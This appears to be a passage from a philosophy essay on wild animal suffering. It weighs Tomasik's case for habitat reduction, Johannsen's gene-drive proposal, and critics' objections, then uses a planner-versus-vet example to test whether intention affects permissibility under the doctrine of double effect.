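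Tomasik argues directly for reducing the number of small wild animals. He thinks most of them experience more suffering than enjoyment, because most die painfully before maturity. He doubts that people could greatly improve their lives, since small mammals, fish and insects are far too numerous to look after, which leaves reducing their numbers. Clearing a forest or paving a field usually causes severe suffering at the time, but afterwards the land supports fewer animals for decades.

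He cites estimates that vertebrate populations roughly halved over 40 years and that invertebrate numbers fell by about 45%. From such changes, he concludes that human activity probably prevents more wild animal suffering than it causes. But he does not welcome all environmental damage, because climate change may make some deserts greener and catching large fish can increase the numbers of the smaller species they eat. He later added that plant growth would have been a better measure than habitat, because irrigating a desert destroys the original habitat but can feed more animals.

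For Tomasik, the population decline is the means of reducing suffering. If the animals' numbers were sure to fall anyway, he would lose his reason for wanting less habitat. For a developer who clears the same land to build a car park, the decline is a side effect.

It is less clear whether Tomasik's argument treats the deaths of existing animals as a means. In the reserve, removing habitat killed 300 animals and prevented 500 births, and the planner intended both, but that assumed half a unit of pain per death. If each death involved 2 units, which seems closer to the severe suffering Tomasik expects, the plan would score −1600. Doing nothing would score −1500 if the 500 births were certain not to happen, so the planner would give up the plan if that alone were guaranteed. With deaths this painful, the planner would intend the prevented births but not the deaths.

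So a more painful clearance can turn the deaths from a means into a side effect. Double effect still requires the agent to show that the benefit justifies the deaths and that no less harmful plan would achieve it, so the deaths are not permissible merely because they are unintended.

Tomasik draws on the economist Yew-Kwang Ng, who wrote in 1995 that having fewer miserable animals would raise overall welfare if nothing else changed. Ng still opposes destroying nature, because he hopes that people will eventually learn to make wild animals' lives better. Tomasik doubts that this is possible without extraordinarily powerful technology. He also appeals to the Asymmetry, on which failing to create happy animals is not bad. If that is right, the chance of creating them in the distant future is a weak reason to let other animals suffer now.

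### Reducing suffering without reducing numbers

In *Defending Wild Animal Ethics*, the philosopher Kyle Johannsen agrees with Tomasik about how badly most young animals fare. He focuses on *r-strategists*, species that produce many offspring and invest little in each one. But he rejects deliberate habitat destruction because it would kill existing animals whose lives are worth living. He thinks killing can be justified only if it is necessary to prevent a far greater harm.

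Another philosopher, Bob Fischer, objected that the benefit might well be large enough to justify the killing. Johannsen had suggested, as an illustration, that saving 10 billion lives would justify killing one individual. Fischer replied that the true threshold is probably much lower, and that an enormous number of future animals would have miserable lives. Johannsen concedes both points and accepts that habitat destruction might meet the threshold. He therefore relies on the requirement that the killing be necessary, and argues that gene editing would be a better option.

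His proposal uses a *gene drive*, a technique that makes a gene more likely to be inherited, so that it spreads through a population. The gene would make pain bother young animals less during roughly their first few weeks, though they would still feel it and could still avoid danger. Researchers have already produced mice with a reduced capacity for suffering. Delon worries that such a gene might interfere with animals' ability to act for themselves. Johannsen replies that this would be a reason to use the gene only in animals with little chance of living long enough to benefit from that ability.

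He also argues that the gene would weaken the case for killing. Preventing 10 billion headaches would not justify killing a person, because a headache is not comparable to death. If the gene changed short lives full of suffering into short lives with only mild pain, preventing those lives would not justify killing either.

In this proposal, a population decline would be undesirable. Johannsen considers the unchanged number of births an advantage, since predators would still have prey and the ecosystem should keep working much as before. In the reserve, the gene would lower average suffering without changing the population.

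Delon and Purves explain in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable* that Johannsen's earlier proposal, from 2017, was instead to use gene drives to lower the fertility of r-strategists, so that fewer young would be born to die early. Having fewer young was the means, but he recognised that this could drive a species to extinction, which he wanted to avoid.

Delon and Purves think nobody can currently predict whether a large intervention of this kind would reduce suffering. A species that produces fewer young may recover less easily from disease, predation or a change in climate, and its predators may starve. Johannsen suggested developing plants that predators could eat instead, but the predators might then compete with their prey for food. A decline that went further than intended would be a harmful side effect.

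They also invoke the distinction between doing harm and allowing it. If people alter a species and its predators starve, they have caused the harm, whereas they only allow the deaths that happen without them. Many people think causing harm is worse. This differs from the distinction between intended and foreseen effects, since people could cause the starvation without intending it.

Delon and Purves see little risk in freeing a deer from a fence, and they recommend starting with small experiments and adjusting the methods based on the results. Johannsen points out that habitat destruction does not reliably reduce the number of r-strategists, though its effects might look easier to predict than those of gene editing. Many r-strategists adapt well to new surroundings, and some generalist species become more common when habitats are disturbed. He thinks only changes that greatly reduce plant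 growth, such as turning land into desert, would have the effect Tomasik wants.

In *Wild animal ethics* (2021), Sebo looks for policies that people with different moral theories could accept. Someone who judges acts only by their consequences might in principle approve of culling animals or paving over their habitat, but in practice the ecological effects would be hard to control, and the killing might make people care less about animals. Someone who believes in animal rights would normally reject killing animals as a means, but might allow killing that is an unavoidable side effect of saving others, or that is done in defence, for the animal's own sake, or when enough other lives are at stake. Sebo suspects these exceptions could be common in the wild, where so many animals affect one another.

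He recommends starting with the suffering that people cause, and reducing it in ways that are respectful and effective. His examples include vaccines, wildlife crossings over roads, and windows that birds are less likely to hit. None of these works by shrinking a population, so if numbers fell because of them, the decline would be a side effect. Deliberately reducing a population by killing animals would have to fall under one of the exceptions.

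### Whether wild lives are bad on balance

Most of these disagreements depend partly on how good wild lives are. The pessimistic case starts from the high rate of early death. Animal Ethics' *Population dynamics and animal suffering* (2023) argues that such deaths are likely to be painful or frightening, and that even among deer, moose, sheep and birds, the young often die at higher rates than adults. Browning and Veit, by contrast, argue that net-positive wild lives are plausible.

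*The Unproven (And Unprovable) Case For Net Wild Animal Suffering*, a reply to Tomasik, argues that nobody can settle whether wild animals' suffering outweighs their happiness, because that would require comparing many hours of eating grass with a few minutes of being eaten alive, and the suffering of many ants with the happiness of a lion. According to the essay, some targeted help may reduce suffering, but it is doubtful that habitat destruction is justified. Sebo expects no single answer for all species, since some wild animals may have lives worth living and others may not.

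Fischer and Johannsen disagree even about the welfare of animals that survive to adulthood. Fischer argues that pain reduces welfare more than an equal amount of pleasure raises it. He adds that people overlook how often they are tired, stressed or uncomfortable, so they probably underestimate how much discomfort wild animals feel.

Johannsen replies that *suffering*, by which he means pain that greatly bothers the individual, matters most. People overlook many minor pains because they have learned to cope with them, and adult animals have presumably learned to cope with some of theirs. Adult animals have also learned to find food and avoid danger. He concludes that they probably have lives worth living, despite great hardship. Most young r-strategists die before they can learn any of this, so their lives are bad, though he leaves open whether it would have been better for them never to have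 lived.

The difference between adults and young matters in deciding whether a cull is harmful. Suppose the reserve has 200 adults, each with 6 units of happiness ahead, and 800 young, each with 1 unit, and every animal has 3 units of suffering ahead. Total welfare is then 200 × 3 − 800 × 2 = −1000, so life in the reserve is bad on balance. Yet shooting an adult makes it 3.5 units worse off, while shooting one of the young makes it 1.5 units better off. Under the planner's formula, both deaths are equally useful.

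Even someone who agrees with Tomasik about the total could therefore conclude that a cull of adults is an intended harm. Sterilizing the adults would avoid this problem because it would prevent the births of young that mostly suffer, without killing the animals whose lives are good.

If we don't know how good an animal's life will be, we can't be sure that killing it would harm it. Suppose the animal is equally likely to have 4 units of happiness ahead or 1, and we value being shot as equivalent to 2.5 units. Shooting it would then make it 1.5 units worse off or 1.5 units better off with equal probability, so the expected effect is zero. But few people would think a vet should put down an animal on those odds. If we consider wrongly ending a good life twice as bad as failing to end a bad one, the vet would need to be more than two-thirds sure that the animal's life would be bad.

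### Whether intention makes an act impermissible

The argument so far has assumed that it matters morally whether the planner intends a harm. McMahan (2009) writes in *Intention, Permissibility, Terrorism, and War* that most moral philosophers accepted this assumption until about forty years earlier. Judith Jarvis Thomson and T. M. Scanlon are among those who reject it.

In *Physician-Assisted Suicide*, Thomson calls the double-effect argument against legalizing assisted suicide a bad one. Holton quotes an example in *Moral resolutions, temptation, and the doctrine of double effect* that shows why one might agree. A doctor asks whether the law permits a lethal injection, and an adviser replies that it depends on what the doctor would intend by giving it. This seems absurd, because the answer ought to depend on the patient's condition and wishes.

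In *Intention and Permissibility*, Scanlon explains why intention seems to matter by distinguishing two uses of a moral principle. We can use it beforehand to decide what to do, or afterwards to judge how someone made a decision. On his view, an intention to harm may show that an agent reasoned badly, but it does not make an otherwise permissible act wrong.

The toxic drug illustrates the objection. Suppose it is the only treatment, and it cures most of the animals but kills 67. At that number, the planner that minimizes total suffering intends the deaths. A vet instead values each survivor's relief at 1 unit, counts each death as a loss of 10 units, and subtracts the same 100 units for using the drug. For the vet, using the drug is worth 933 − 670 − 100 = 163 units more than doing nothing. The vet does not intend the deaths, because the vet would still use the drug if the same deaths were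 going to happen without it.

The vet and the planner give the same drug to the same animals, with the same results. It would be strange if the vet were allowed to do this and the planner were not. It would be stranger still if the planner were allowed to kill 66 animals but not 67 because its intention changes at 67. Scanlon could say that the treatment is permissible for both or for neither, and that the planner's fault is its attitude to the deaths.

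One way to defend double effect is to change whose intention counts. FitzPatrick (2003), in *Acts, intentions, and moral permissibility*, argues that the objection misunderstands the doctrine, and reformulates it using the distinction between a type of act and a particular instance of it. Stuchlik, quoted in Giebel (2016), makes the related proposal that an act is permissible in certain circumstances if someone with reasonable beliefs about those circumstances *could* perform it without acting badly. On this view, the agent's own intention matters to the separate question of whether that agent acts well or badly.

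This gives a sensible answer about the drug. The vet could use it without intending the deaths, so it is permissible for the planner too, provided the benefit is large enough to justify the deaths. If a harmless treatment were available at the same price, the vet and anyone else who wanted to cure the animals and regretted killing them would always choose it.

It is much harder to find an acceptable intention for the cull. Shooting doesn't cure any animals, so the vet would count it only as a loss. The cull benefits the planner only through the deaths. Anyone defending it as permissible would have to argue that the deaths are good for the animals, as in euthanasia, or that enough is at stake to justify intending a harm.

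Critics can ask why an act should be permissible because it could be done with a good intention, when it is not impermissible because it could be done with a bad one. Almost any act could be done for a bad reason, so a rule that treated the two alike would both permit and forbid the same act. A defender could answer that an act is permissible if an adequate justification for it exists, and that a bad reason does not remove that justification. But Scanlon could accept much of this answer, since the justification now consists of facts about the situation rather than the agent's actual intentions.

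According to Karol Wołk, Scanlon targets only an absolutist version of double effect, in which permissibility depends solely on intention. The versions in the Stanford Encyclopedia also require a proportionate benefit, and the non-absolutist version allows some intended harms. Still, the example of the vet and the planner is a problem for any version in which an agent's own intention can affect whether an act is permissible. Defenders can reply that double effect is intuitively appealing, which counts in its favour. *Defending the Doctrine of Double Effect* observes that even critics of the doctrine acknowledge this appeal and feel a need to argue against it at length.

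If Thomson and Scanlon are right, we cannot determine from the formal definitions of intention alone whether a cull is permissible. The definitions could still help us judge the planner rather than the plan. Wołk describes Scanlon as separating whether an action is permissible from what it expresses and when blame is appropriate. A planner that kills 67 animals because their deaths are useful has a different attitude towards them from a vet who accepts the same deaths with regret, and the guarantee test detects that difference.

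The definitions could also help us apply Stuchlik's principle. We could ask whether any acceptable utility function would lead an agent to choose the same plan without intending the deaths, rather than what the actual planner intends. When there is no harmless treatment, for example, the vet's utility function would lead an agent to choose the toxic drug without intending the deaths. Deciding which utility functions are acceptable would still require a moral judgment that the causal model cannot supply.

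Intention also matters to anyone deciding whether to put the planner in charge of a reserve. If only one drug were available, the planner and the vet would make the same choice, but only the vet would have a reason to look for a safer one.
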